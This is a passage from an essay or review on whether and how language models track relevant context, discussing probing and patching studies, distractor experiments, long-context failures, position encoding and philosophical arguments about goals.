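| RULER, Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| RULER, Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | 75.5 | 67.8 |
| Two-step questions, Llama-3.1-8B, 128,000 tokens | 92 | 92 |
| Two-step questions, Mistral-7B, 32,000 tokens | 91 | 66 |

Llama scored 14.8 on RULER, a set of 13 long-context tasks, when it had only the recent text. It therefore needed information from further back, but it could do without most of the positions. Mistral's score fell more, especially on two-step questions, where the system often failed to find the text for the first step.

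## Whether hidden states encode relevance

Hidden states might be a better place to look for relevance than attention weights, which don't show what a head passes on or what later layers do with it. Hidden states contain the results of both steps. But a model could use the right context without representing relevance as such. In Maria's story, the query at the last "green" only has to match the key vector at "pot", and the model doesn't have to represent the first sentence as relevant. If models do represent relevance, researchers should be able to read that representation and test what it does.

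Two groups have looked for an encoding of relevance in hidden states by giving models a search query and a passage and asking whether the passage is relevant. Both used human labels, so they studied task relevance.

### Swapping relevant and irrelevant passages

Liu, Mao and Wen (2025), in *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?*, applied activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They took 100 queries from a collection of web searches and paired each with one passage that people had marked relevant and one irrelevant passage, cut to the same length. The prompt asked whether the passage answered the query. They then reran the prompt with the irrelevant passage, replacing one component's output with its output from the run with the relevant passage.

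They measured the model's preference as its score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and calculated the effect of each patch as

effect = (patched preference − irrelevant preference) / (relevant preference − irrelevant preference)

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the preference for "yes". For example, if the preference is 4 with the relevant passage, −2 with the irrelevant one and 0.1 after patching, the effect is 2.1 / 6 = 0.35.

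The position where patching mattered most changed from layer to layer:

1. In the early layers, patching had the largest effects at the passage and the query.
2. In the middle layers, it had large effects at the instruction.
3. From layer 15 onwards, those effects were close to zero, and the effect at the last token grew. Patching the attention output there at layer 15 had an effect of 0.35.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model first takes in the passage and query, then combines them with the instruction, and finally prepares its answer. They found a similar pattern when they asked the model which of two passages was more relevant, and in models from the Qwen and Mistral families.

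The large early effects at the passage are little evidence of whether hidden states encode relevance. The passage comes before the query in these prompts, so its hidden states can't depend on the query. Copying them from the other run mostly gives the model the words of the relevant passage. The model can only compare the passage with the query at the query or later, and a few heads in layers 8 and 10 attend from the query to the passage in a way that affects the answer. But even the strongest of these had an effect of only about 0.1, so no single head accounts for most of the effect on the answer.

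Liu and colleagues tested whether the model depends on these heads by replacing the heads' outputs with averages. The table shows the F1 score for judging single passages, where guessing would score about 0.5.

| Heads replaced | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.91 |
| 80 random heads | 0.91 |
| 20 with the largest effects at the passage | 0.90 |
| 20 with the largest effects at the query | 0.81 |
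| 20 with the largest effects at the instruction | 0.78 |
| 20 with the largest effects at the last token | 0.55 |
| All four groups together | 0.47 |

The four groups make up less than a tenth of the model's heads, and without them it could no longer judge relevance. But most of the damage came from heads at the last token, including one in the final layer that directly promotes "yes" or "no". Replacing that head could harm the model's answers to any yes-or-no question, so some of the drop may come from losing the ability to say "yes" or "no". A test on unrelated yes-or-no questions would show how much. Liu and colleagues also say they can't claim these heads are sufficient for the task.

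### Reading relevance at every layer

Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal*, gave six instruction-tuned models of 4 to 9 billion parameters more than 11,000 pairs of queries and passages that people had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the human grade from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

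There were only 54 queries, each with many passages. The researchers kept all the passages for a query together when they split the data into training and test sets. Otherwise a probe could have done well on the test set by learning, for instance, that most passages for a particular query were relevant.

They measured agreement with people using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

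The correction for chance agreement matters because 68% of the passages had grade 0. A judge that called every passage irrelevant would agree with people 68% of the time but have a κ of zero.

The probes did worst in the early layers and best in the middle to late ones. Individual queries followed the same pattern, with the best layer usually in the second half of the network. The table compares the models' own answers with probes at layers chosen on separate validation data. The lenient cut-off counts grades 1 to 3 as relevant, and the strict one counts only 2 and 3.

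| Model | Probe, lenient | Answer, lenient | Probe, strict | Answer, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Aya-Expanse-8B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

The probes agreed with people more closely than the models' answers did for five of the six models under the lenient cut-off and for three under the strict one. None of the agreement values is high, so a linear probe on one hidden state recovers only part of what people mean by relevance.

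### Why probes and answers disagree

Bernardelle and colleagues suggest that models can represent relevance internally without expressing it properly in their answers. That may be true, but a simpler explanation could account for much of the gap between the probe's results and the model's answers. The probe learns from human labels how strictly to judge relevance, whereas the model isn't given that standard.

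Suppose a model ranks ten passages in exactly the right order but calls the top seven relevant, while people accept only the top three. It agrees with people on six passages, and its κ is (0.6 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.31. A probe that used the same ranking with the right cut-off would reach a κ of 1. The model would already have expressed everything it represented about the order, so its lower κ would come only from its cut-off.

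The differences between models fit this explanation. Aya gave the top grade to 37% of passages, while people gave it to 5.7%. Llama and Gemma also gave grades that were much too high, and these three models had the largest gaps. Qwen2.5-7B gave grades in proportions closest to the human ones, and its answers outperformed its probes.

A probe can also detect information that plays no part in the model's behaviour. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes a probe that distinguished three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Differences in task format explained the whole result, and causal tests showed no link between what the probe detected and how the model reasoned. Relevance probes carry the same risk, because relevant and irrelevant passages can differ in many ways besides relevance.

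Conversely, a model can locate the right text but make too little use of it. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) used attention heads to find relevant text, then changed its position information so that the model treated it as closer to the question. On three tasks, Qwen2.5-7B's average scores with this method were within 1.2 points of its scores when people had marked the evidence by hand. Moving the hand-marked evidence closer raised the model's score on NoLiMa, the needle test with little shared wording, by 17.6 to 21.2 points. So the heads had mostly found the right text, but the unmodified model hadn't made full use of it.

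### Controls for word overlap and topic

Relevant passages tend to share words with the query, so a probe that seems to detect relevance may be detecting word overlap. Liu and colleagues partly controlled for this by taking their irrelevant passages from the top 100 results of BM25, a search method that scores passages by the query words they contain. Those passages also shared words with the query, although the relevant ones may have shared more.

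The strict cut-off used by Bernardelle and colleagues partially controls for topic, because it counts on-topic passages that don't answer the query as irrelevant. Under this cut-off, the probes' κ fell for every model, from 0.38 to 0.24 for Aya. Part of the drop could be because relevant passages are also rarer under the strict cut-off. The study doesn't compare its probes with a classifier that uses only the words, which would be the most direct control.

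It does include a test across seven languages. A probe trained on queries and passages in one language recovered some information about relevance in the others, again mostly in the middle and late layers, but it did worse than a probe trained on the language being tested. The transfer shows that the probes don't depend entirely on particular words, but they could still be detecting word overlap, because a Swahili passage can repeat words from a Swahili query, just as in English.

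*Structured but Silent* (2026) applied a stronger control to probes that read which capabilities a request requires, testing them on 220 requests with misleading wording. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' accuracy fell from 94% on ordinary requests to 60% on these, while a classifier that only counted words fell from 83% to 39%. The hidden states did contain more than the wording, but the ordinary test had made the probes look much better than they were. A similar test for relevance would use passages that repeat the query without answering it, and passages that answer it in other words.

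Correlational evidence suggests that models may also judge relevance partly by word overlap. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied a language model fine-tuned to rank search results. Most of the improvement came from a small set of middle layers, and it coincided with more attention to rare words and to links between the query and the document, which are the cues that BM25 uses.

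Some tasks can be solved by word overlap alone. *MoE-Context* (2026) tested whether a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, could pick out which of 16 blocks of text was needed to answer a question. The model ranked the right block first in 81 of 120 cases, or 111 with the help of a trained probe, while a keyword search did so in all 120. After trying a second kind of question, the paper concluded that the probe had "learned the training task, not relevance in general".

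### Models that nobody asks about relevance

The main limitation of both relevance studies is that they asked instruction-tuned models to judge relevance and then looked for the judgment. A model about to answer "yes" or "no" must differ internally between the two cases, so finding a difference at the last token isn't surprising. The judgment can also change with the instructions. *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (2025) contrasts prompts that give the model different roles, and patches activations between them to find the components responsible. These results don't show that a model represents relevance when it is only reading or continuing a text.

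*How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG* (Yeh and Li, 2026) studied a task closer to ordinary use, answering trivia questions. Each prompt contained a question, either alone or with a relevant passage, a distractor or a random passage. One question was who set fire to his guitar at the Monterey Pop festival in 1967. The relevant passage named Jimi Hendrix, and the distractor discussed the festival without mentioning him.

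In two-dimensional plots of the last token's hidden states, random passages moved the states of instruction-tuned models far from where they were with no passage, while relevant passages moved them much less. In Llama 4, the states for random passages formed a separate group by layer 23. Those for relevant passages and distractors began to separate much later and still partly overlapped at the final layer.

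Yeh and Li think the large shift shows that the models recognize useless context. But the shift almost disappeared in base models. The table shows the share of trivia questions that two versions of Gemma 3 27B answered correctly. "Easy" questions are ones a model could answer without a passage.

| Passage | Base, easy | Base, hard | Instruction-tuned, easy | Instruction-tuned, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
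| Relevant | 92.4% | 52.5% | 90.4% | 65.2% |
| Distractor | 79.5% | 14.8% | 8.5% | 0.7% |
| Random | 89.4% | 15.6% | 1.7% | 0% |

When given a random passage, the instruction-tuned model declined to answer about 98% of the questions, including easy ones, so the large shift in its hidden states probably reflects a coming refusal more than relevance. The base model seldom declined. It mostly ignored random passages on easy questions and answered far more hard questions when the passage was relevant. Its behaviour therefore depended on relevance, even though the plots showed almost no shift in its hidden states. The plots include only the two directions in which the hidden states vary most, so they could miss a smaller difference in other directions. A probe trained to separate relevant passages from distractors in a base model would be a better test, but Yeh and Li did not report one.

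### Facts gathered when the question arrives

A study of a different task gives a reason a base model might not label context as relevant while reading it. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave base models short texts about objects in seven boxes. Each text lists what is in each box, then describes changes, such as putting a watch into Box 1 or removing a jar from Box 2, and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to continue. The prompt includes nothing about relevance, but only some of the earlier statements matter to the answer.

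The researchers trained two sets of probes on the hidden state at the final "the". The first set predicted which box each object was in, and the second predicted only whether an object was in the box the text had just named. In CodeLlama-13B, the first set was right for less than 30% of the objects mentioned (chance was about 12%), and the second was right nearly 90% of the time (chance was about 50%). The second figure is inflated because most objects aren't in the named box. The second set found 63% of the objects that were in that box, and 57% of the objects it placed there were actually there. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same contrast between the two sets.

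They also looked for a running record at the box number in each statement, but the probes did much worse there. In CodeLlama, the probes found only 29% of the objects that were in the box at that point, and 13% of the objects they placed there were correct. Tang and colleagues conclude that the models gather the facts about one box once the text has named it, rather than updating a record of all the boxes as they read. A linear probe could miss a record stored in a more complicated form, but the conclusion fits how attention works, since earlier hidden states remain available and don't need to be summarized in advance.

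In Maria's story, a model could likewise store the information about the pot at the word "pot" and look it up when it reaches the blank. It couldn't usefully label the first sentence as relevant before then, because the blank might have been about the bus instead.

The box experiments also show that a probe can read information the model doesn't use. When a statement removes an object from a box, probes can read the removal from the hidden states at both the object and the box number. Erasing this information at the object made the model list the object again, but erasing it at the box number didn't, even though the probes had read it more accurately there.

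The model therefore seems to mark an object as removed without taking into account which box it was removed from. Tang and colleagues predicted that this would cause mistakes when a text describes removing a hat from Box 0 but the hat is in Box 3. CodeLlama wrongly left the object out of its answer about Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%.

### When training rewards planning ahead

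Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 only on next-token prediction, using artificial maths problems. Each problem described many quantities, and its solution calculated only those needed for the answer. Before the model began its solution, a probe on its hidden states could predict whether a given quantity would be needed, with about 90% to 99.9% accuracy. Probes on an untrained network were much less accurate.

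The probe's errors also matched the model's. When a correct solution included an unnecessary quantity, the probe had wrongly classified it as necessary in 51% to 83% of cases, depending on the test. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce a representation of task relevance, at least when the training text consistently leaves out what isn't needed.

Ye and colleagues also report that the model computes which quantities depend on which before the question appears. This seems to conflict with the box experiments, but the probes were different. Ye and colleagues added the names of the quantities to the end of the text and read the hidden state after them, so the model could compute the dependency at that point from the earlier text. The probes in the box experiments had to recover every object's location from a single hidden state. The maths result therefore shows that the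 model can compute a dependency when the text names the quantities, but not that it had already stored every dependency.

Transformers can learn to compute a full state if their training requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to report the order of a set of objects after each of a series of shuffles. Many of the models learned to combine neighbouring shuffles, layer by layer, until they had the effect of the whole series. In this task, every shuffle can affect the final order, so the model can't ignore any of them. In the box task, most statements don't matter to the answer, and a model can wait until the text names a box before using the few that do.

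## Where models lose track of relevant context

A model that selects facts after reading the question can still select the wrong ones, and these mistakes can show how it makes the selection. If it relies on cues learned from its training corpus, it should fail when a usually reliable cue leads to the wrong words, and training on such cases should help. On the predictive-processing account, it should fail when it gives unreliable evidence too much weight. An architectural limit should cause errors in long texts even when they contain nothing misleading.

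### Extra sentences in maths problems

In the problem "Maria buys 3 pots for £4 each. Her brother is 12. How much does she pay?", the brother's age doesn't affect the answer. In 2023, Shi, Chen and colleagues added one irrelevant sentence to each of a set of school maths problems, and the language models of the time solved noticeably fewer of them. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) classifies these additions as easy distractors and also uses harder ones meant to mislead.

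Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, varied the number of distractors in each problem. They built each problem from a network of quantities, such as the number of supermarkets on each campus, in which some quantities depend on others. The answer required only the quantities along one path. They added between 1 and 15 quantities outside that path as distractors, then wrote the whole problem as sentences in shuffled order. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

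On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. All six models tested became less accurate as distractors were added. Some of the difficulty was unrelated to relevance, because the problems used arithmetic modulo 5, in which 3 + 4 = 2. The accuracy figures also understate how often the models got the final answer right.

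Yang and colleagues investigated the cause by training copies of a one-billion-parameter model on problems with different numbers of distractors, then testing them on problems of up to 15 steps.

| Distractors in training problems | Accuracy without distractors | Accuracy with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 35.9% |
| Few | 67.3% | 64.8% |
| Many | 82.3% | 78.0% |

The same architecture could ignore most distractors once its training had rewarded it for doing so. In problems without distractors, using every quantity always works, and training strengthens any cue that works. Ordinary maths problems probably teach a similar habit. *DAGGER* (2026), which studied maths problems in Bengali, counted an average of 0.21 distractors per training problem and 2.7 per altered test problem.

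Precision explains these failures less well. The irrelevant sentences in the maths problems are as clear and true as the others, so a model that weighted each sentence by its reliability would give them just as much weight.

Irrelevant information distracts people too. Yang and colleagues compare their results with the flanker task, introduced in 1974, in which people respond to a target letter and become slower and less accurate as the number of distracting letters grows. The pattern is similar, but reacting quickly to letters is very different from solving a written problem, so the comparison doesn't show how people working on paper would handle a problem with 15 irrelevant facts.

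### Text that resembles the question

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven reasoning models on 11 sets of problems. Each problem appeared alone, with a random document, with a random chat history, or with a passage that a language model had written to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table shows some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores.

| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Passage resembling the question |
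|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG (questions that combine several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.2 |
| TauBench (customer service in a shop) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 25.2 |
| Mean of all 11 tests | 80.2 | 74.2 | 57.0 |

Lee and colleagues report larger drops because they use the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. For the weakest model, they report a fall of 80.6%, but the ordinary mean of the same scores fell by 45%. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 are much more capable, so the results are better evidence about causes than about how often current models fail.

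Gemini's performance fell mostly because the added text resembled the question. The learned-representation account predicts this, since text that resembles a question usually helps to answer it. *UNREAL* (2026) found the same on NoLiMa. With the right passage always present, distractors retrieved by a search hurt performance more than the same number of random ones, and the gap widened as the number of distractors grew. One exception is DeepSeek-R1 on MultihopRAG, which scored 70.0 with nothing added, 63.3 with a passage that resembled the question, and 41.0 with a random document.

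Some of Lee and colleagues' results look more like a failure to weigh uncertain evidence. Giving the models tools such as a search function improved their performance on problems without distractors, but when there were distractors, they did worse than models without tools. Lee and colleagues think the models relied on whatever the tools returned. To distinguish this from an effect of resemblance, a researcher would have to keep a passage's wording the same and change only how reliable its source had been.

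When distractors were present, accuracy fell as the models wrote longer chains of reasoning, though harder problems may have caused both the longer chains and the lower accuracy. The models also attended more to distractors when they answered wrongly.

With similar passages, reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers raised Qwen3-4B's mean score from 34.4 to 40.8. The score reached 42.9 when the model was also rewarded for identifying the helpful information. The gain was much smaller than in the maths experiment, where the same generator produced the training and test distractors.

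### Relevant text in different words

Conversely, a relevant sentence may not look like the question. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) hid sentences such as one saying that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, then asked which character had been to Dresden. The sentence and the question share no key words, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden to connect them.

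NoLiMa tested 13 models that could supposedly handle at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens, 11 of them scored less than half as high as they had on short texts. GPT-4o's score fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. The task became much easier when the question and the hidden sentence shared wording, and harder when an irrelevant sentence contained a word from the question. The bus sentence in Maria's story is a distractor of this kind.

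*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs*, from November 2026, reports the same weakness in two small models. QA-1 is a set of questions about documents, and the documents usually share words with the questions.

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, QA-1 | 86.4 | 77.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, QA-1 | 85.2 | 75.4 |
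| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 4.0 |

The good scores on short texts show that models can select by meaning. But a match in meaning seems weaker than a match in wording, and softmax could greatly reduce the weight on a weak match in a long text. Suppose a head gives the relevant token a score of 12 when it shares words with the question and 8 when it is only related in meaning, and every other token scores 0. The weight on the relevant token is then exp(score) / [exp(score) + number of other tokens].

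| Other tokens | Weight with shared words | Weight with related meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 8,000 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| 32,000 | 0.84 | 0.09 |

A single distractor with a score of 12 would also get 55 times the weight of a relevant token with a score of 8. The failure therefore occurs both because the learned match is too weak and because softmax divides attention among more tokens as the text grows. Training could offset the effect of longer text by strengthening the match. Raising the relevant token's score by ln 32, or about 3.5, would give it the same weight at 32,000 tokens as at 1,000.

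### Position and length

*Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known study of position, found that models answered questions best when the relevant document came at the start or end of the prompt and worst when it came in the middle. Ye and colleagues, who developed DySCO, note that this effect is weaker in modern models. The problem of length has been more persistent. Modarressi and colleagues placed the relevant sentence at the same positions near the end of shorter and longer texts. On questions that required two steps of inference, performance depended more on the length of the text than on the position of the sentence.

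A model can fail on a long text by not finding the evidence, or by finding it and not using it properly. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes failure to the search. It extends NoLiMa to texts of a million characters and requires models to cite the sentences that support their answers. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) conclude nearly the opposite in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. The two studies set different tasks, and Du and colleagues deliberately made the evidence easy to find.

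One experiment put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, with irrelevant essays in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the whole text of 970 out of 1,000 MMLU problems without a mistake, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. The recitation was a separate test, however, and a model that can repeat the evidence on request may still fail to look it up when solving the problem.

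Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. Finally, they masked the filler. The model could then attend only to the evidence and the question, but it still treated them as 30,000 tokens apart.

| Task | Llama, no filler | Change with masked filler | Mistral-7B, no filler | Change with masked filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
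| School maths | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| Writing code | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

Masked tokens get no attention, so competition from the filler can't explain these drops. The remaining difference is distance, which affects attention through the way a model encodes positions. Llama, Mistral and most other current models use *rotary position encoding*. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotate each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For a query and a key *m* tokens apart, one pair adds this much to their dot product:

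length of query pair × length of key pair × cos(*m* × speed + starting angle)

Suppose the two lengths multiply to 4, the starting angle is zero and the speed is 0.0001 radians per token. The pair adds 4.0 to the attention score at a distance of 100 tokens, 2.2 at 10,000 and −4.0 at 30,000. A match that raised the relevant word's score when the word was nearby now lowers it. Different pairs rotate at different speeds, and developers slow the rotation for models that read long texts, but a model may still not have learned queries and keys that work at distances that were rare in training.

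Du and colleagues also think that unfamiliar distances are the cause, and one of their results supports this. On the coding task, filling the gap with spaces lowered Llama's score by only 19.4 points, while masking the filler lowered it more. A masked gap of 30,000 tokens is easier to ignore than spaces, but it is also unlike anything in ordinary training text.

The November 2026 study gives more direct evidence that position encoding matters. Making the relevant text seem closer to the question raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on NoLiMa from 17.2 to 29.1 at 32,000 tokens, and from 36.7 to 56.5 at 4,000 tokens. The gain was larger at 4,000 tokens, so the problem isn't confined to very long distances.

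Du and colleagues also argue that length alone harms performance, regardless of the distance between the evidence and the question. In another test, they put the blank spaces before the evidence so that it stayed next to the question. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. But these spaces weren't masked, so they could still take attention away from the evidence. The other experiment removed this competition but not the distance, so softmax competition and position encoding together could explain the results without any separate effect of length. Ye and colleagues found that retrieval heads still rank the right link highly while giving it less attention, which suggests that competition plays a part.

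Neither cause makes failure inevitable at these lengths. With up to 30,000 spaces between evidence and question, GPT-4o added the listed numbers perfectly and lost at most 8.5 points on school maths, while Gemini 2.0 did better on school maths than without the spaces. Changing the procedure also helps weaker models. When Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence and then solve the problem from a new, short prompt, its accuracy on school maths with about 26,000 tokens of filler rose from 35.5% to 66.7%.

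### Testing the frame problem directly

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turns the frame problem into a written test for 13 models. Each model plays a city guide and reads ten facts, including that mimosa is in bloom in a park, that trains are late and that a block of flats could collapse at any moment. It has to say which facts affect the route to the library and which it can ignore. The prompt then adds a closed path and a trip to a museum, and the model has to revise the route.

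Each model answered five times, and GPT-4o graded the answers out of 60. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The base version of a small Llama model scored 5.4 and its instruction-tuned version 27.8, so the test partly measures how well a model follows instructions.

The grading is a weak point because GPT-4o was the only grader and also one of the models tested, and no human checked its scores. Two versions of Phi-3, one of them compressed, scored 28 and 19, although Oka describes the content of their answers as superficially identical, so differences of a few points between the leading models mean little.

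A more basic limitation is that the prompt lists all the facts. Dennett's robots failed because they couldn't examine every fact they knew, but a list of ten is easy to sort. Although o3 judged task relevance well, the test doesn't measure whether a model would think of an important fact that nobody had mentioned, as someone choosing margarine might think of Borneo.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, studied the narrower frame problem, which is how to work out what an action leaves unchanged. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 descriptions of simple worlds of blocks, crates and trucks, followed by up to 19 actions, and asked about the result. The models sometimes changed the state of an object that an action hadn't affected, and sometimes failed to change the state of one that it had. They also missed indirect effects. For example, when an action moved one block off another, a model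 might fail to infer that the lower block now had nothing on top of it. Wu and Liu don't say how often each mistake occurred.

The descriptions state the facts and rules plainly, so noisy evidence doesn't explain these mistakes. They are easier to explain by what models learn from text. Writers rarely mention that a crate is still where it was, so a model gets little direct training in keeping track of unchanged facts. Models also seem to rely on familiar situations. On questions about the effects of actions, all three models did worst in a world called Mystery, a transport puzzle that planning researchers had disguised with odd names. GPT-4o scored 45.5% there, compared with 79% to 90% in the other worlds. But Mystery had only about 23 such questions, and the worlds differ in more than their names.

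The architecture may also contribute. A transformer doesn't overwrite the hidden states of earlier statements when something changes, so a later position has to combine the old fact with every action that affected it. Wu and Liu's method avoids this by calling the model once for each action and having it write out the complete new state, including what stayed the same. With this method, GPT-4o's score on the Mystery questions rose to 91.3%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 52.2% to 100%. The weaker GPT-4o-mini sometimes did worse than when it answered directly, because a mistake in one written state carries over into all the later ones.

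## Whether a system without goals can track relevance

Even a model that never fell for a distractor might not track relevance in the sense that many philosophers have in mind. They usually mean agent relevance, and their argument against language models is short:

1. Things are relevant only in relation to an agent's goals or needs.
2. A language model has no goals or needs of its own.
3. So a language model doesn't track relevance. It only reproduces traces, left in text, of what was relevant to people.

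The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. A vet examining a dog looks for what matters to the dog's health, so it is possible to track relevance to someone else's goals. To rule this out, the argument needs a further premise, that nothing can track relevance unless some things matter to it. The most developed defence of the argument draws on biology.

### Relevance and living things

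In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) extend Vervaeke's theory of relevance realization from human minds to all organisms. They say that the relevance of a feature depends on an organism's goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them. These goals come from the organism's way of existing. A bacterium, for example, constantly rebuilds itself from materials it takes in, and would fall apart if it stopped. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison bad, even if it isn't aware of either. Its actions change its surroundings, and therefore what it can do next and which goals are worth pursuing.

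They contrast this with an algorithm, which works in a "small world" where someone has already defined the possible inputs, the operations and what counts as success. In their view, an algorithm never even meets the problem of relevance. They also argue that no algorithm could fully capture how organisms solve it, for three main reasons:

- Nobody can list all the features that might matter, because there is no end to the ways of dividing up a situation.
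- Relevant features have no property in common that a program could test for.
- Choosing which features to search is itself a problem of relevance, so it needs another search, and so on without end.

The last of these resembles the regress Dreyfus found in Minsky's frames. Jaeger and colleagues add that a program with several frames and rules for choosing between them just has one larger frame.

These reasons count against a program that must list the candidates before choosing among them, but a transformer learns its weights without anyone listing the relevant features. Jaeger and colleagues reply that machine learning still has a frame, though an indirect one. For a language model, that frame would include its vocabulary and its loss. The vocabulary isn't much of a restriction, since 26 letters don't limit what English books can be about. The loss is a more serious restriction, because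 the model can't change what counts as success.

They also compare their claim with Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unproved. This is only an analogy, since the theorems don't show that organisms can do anything algorithms can't. They accept that algorithms can superficially imitate relevance realization, so a model that chose the right facts in every test wouldn't disprove their claim.

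Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply a similar standard to chatbots. They require three things of an agent:

- *Individuality* means that the system produces or maintains itself. Language models depend on people for this, and it isn't even clear whether "the system" is the network's operations, the text it processes or the hardware.
- *Normativity* means that staying in existence gives the system its own standards of success and failure. A language model is under no such threat, and its developers set its loss and rewards.
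- *Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of its actions. A model responds to prompts, but its output becomes new input and can steer what it does next, so they think it partly meets this condition, especially when it has memory and tools.

They conclude that language models aren't autonomous agents, but they don't dismiss the output as meaningless. They call it "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that express people's purposes, and "purpose-bound", because fine-tuning keeps it within limits that people can interpret. This is a more careful version of the claim about traces. They mention elsewhere that reasoning models often have self-evaluation built in, so one piece of their evidence, that models don't detect their mistakes unless asked, applies less well to those models. The first two conditions don't depend on that evidence.

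### Prediction with and without action

Another objection is that language models learn passively. *Generating meaning*, by a team including Pezzulo, Parr, Clark and Friston, argues that an organism's model of the world has to predict and control the effects of its own actions. Each action therefore tests the model, and the team considers such tests essential to genuine understanding. If Maria lifts the pot and finds no key, she learns that she was wrong, and other hiding places become relevant. A language model that writes "pot" doesn't find out whether the key is there.

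Text contains the results of many tests that other people ran, including stories in which someone lifts the pot and finds the key gone. A passive learner can use those results, but it can't run a test that nobody wrote about.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, reply that passivity is a matter of degree. People publish what models write, carry out their plans and pick up ideas from them, and some of the effects end up in later training text. The authors think the main thing missing is a fast loop from a model's actions back to its learning. They describe three ways to close it, from the loosest to the tightest:

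1. Developers train a new model on web pages that include an older model's output.
2. Developers fine-tune later versions of a model on its conversations with users.
3. A model learns continuously from its own outputs and users' responses.

A model that searches the web and reads the results already has a weaker form of this loop, although what it finds doesn't change its weights. Kulveit and colleagues expect that closing the loop fully would lead models to change the world to match their predictions, without anyone intending it.

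Suppose a chatbot tells millions of people that spare keys are usually under green pots. Some of them start hiding keys there and writing about it, so "pot" becomes easier for the next model to predict. People's behaviour has changed to match the prediction, but where they keep their keys still makes no difference to the model. An animal that acts to bring about the state it expects, such as being fed, needs that state to survive. Feeding a model's effects on the world back into its training would therefore answer the objection about passive learning, but not the one about needs.

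### Relevance to other people's goals

One reply to the main argument rejects its first premise and holds that relevance requires a question, such as what the next word will be, but not a goal. Dark clouds are relevant to whether it will rain, even if nobody cares about the weather. Predictive relevance fits this account, since its formula compares two probabilities and has no term for an agent. A defender of the premise can answer that there are endlessly many questions and that only goals make some of them worth asking. For a language model, the developers chose the question, and training on it was enough to produce attention heads that find the right passage, with no goal beyond the training objective.

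A different reply accepts that relevance depends on goals but says that a model can learn about them from text. Suppose Maria's story has a new ending:

> Maria keeps the spare key under the green pot. A green bus went by. To catch up with her brother, she ran after the green ___

The answer is now "bus". The first two sentences haven't changed, but Maria has a different goal, so a different sentence is relevant. A model that gets both endings right for the right reason has to take into account how the pot and the bus help or hinder her. Jaeger and colleagues use the same relation to explain relevance, except that here the goals are Maria's and not the model's. When Ye, Xu and colleagues trained a model only on prediction, using artificial maths problems, it learned something similar, a representation of which quantities the answer required.

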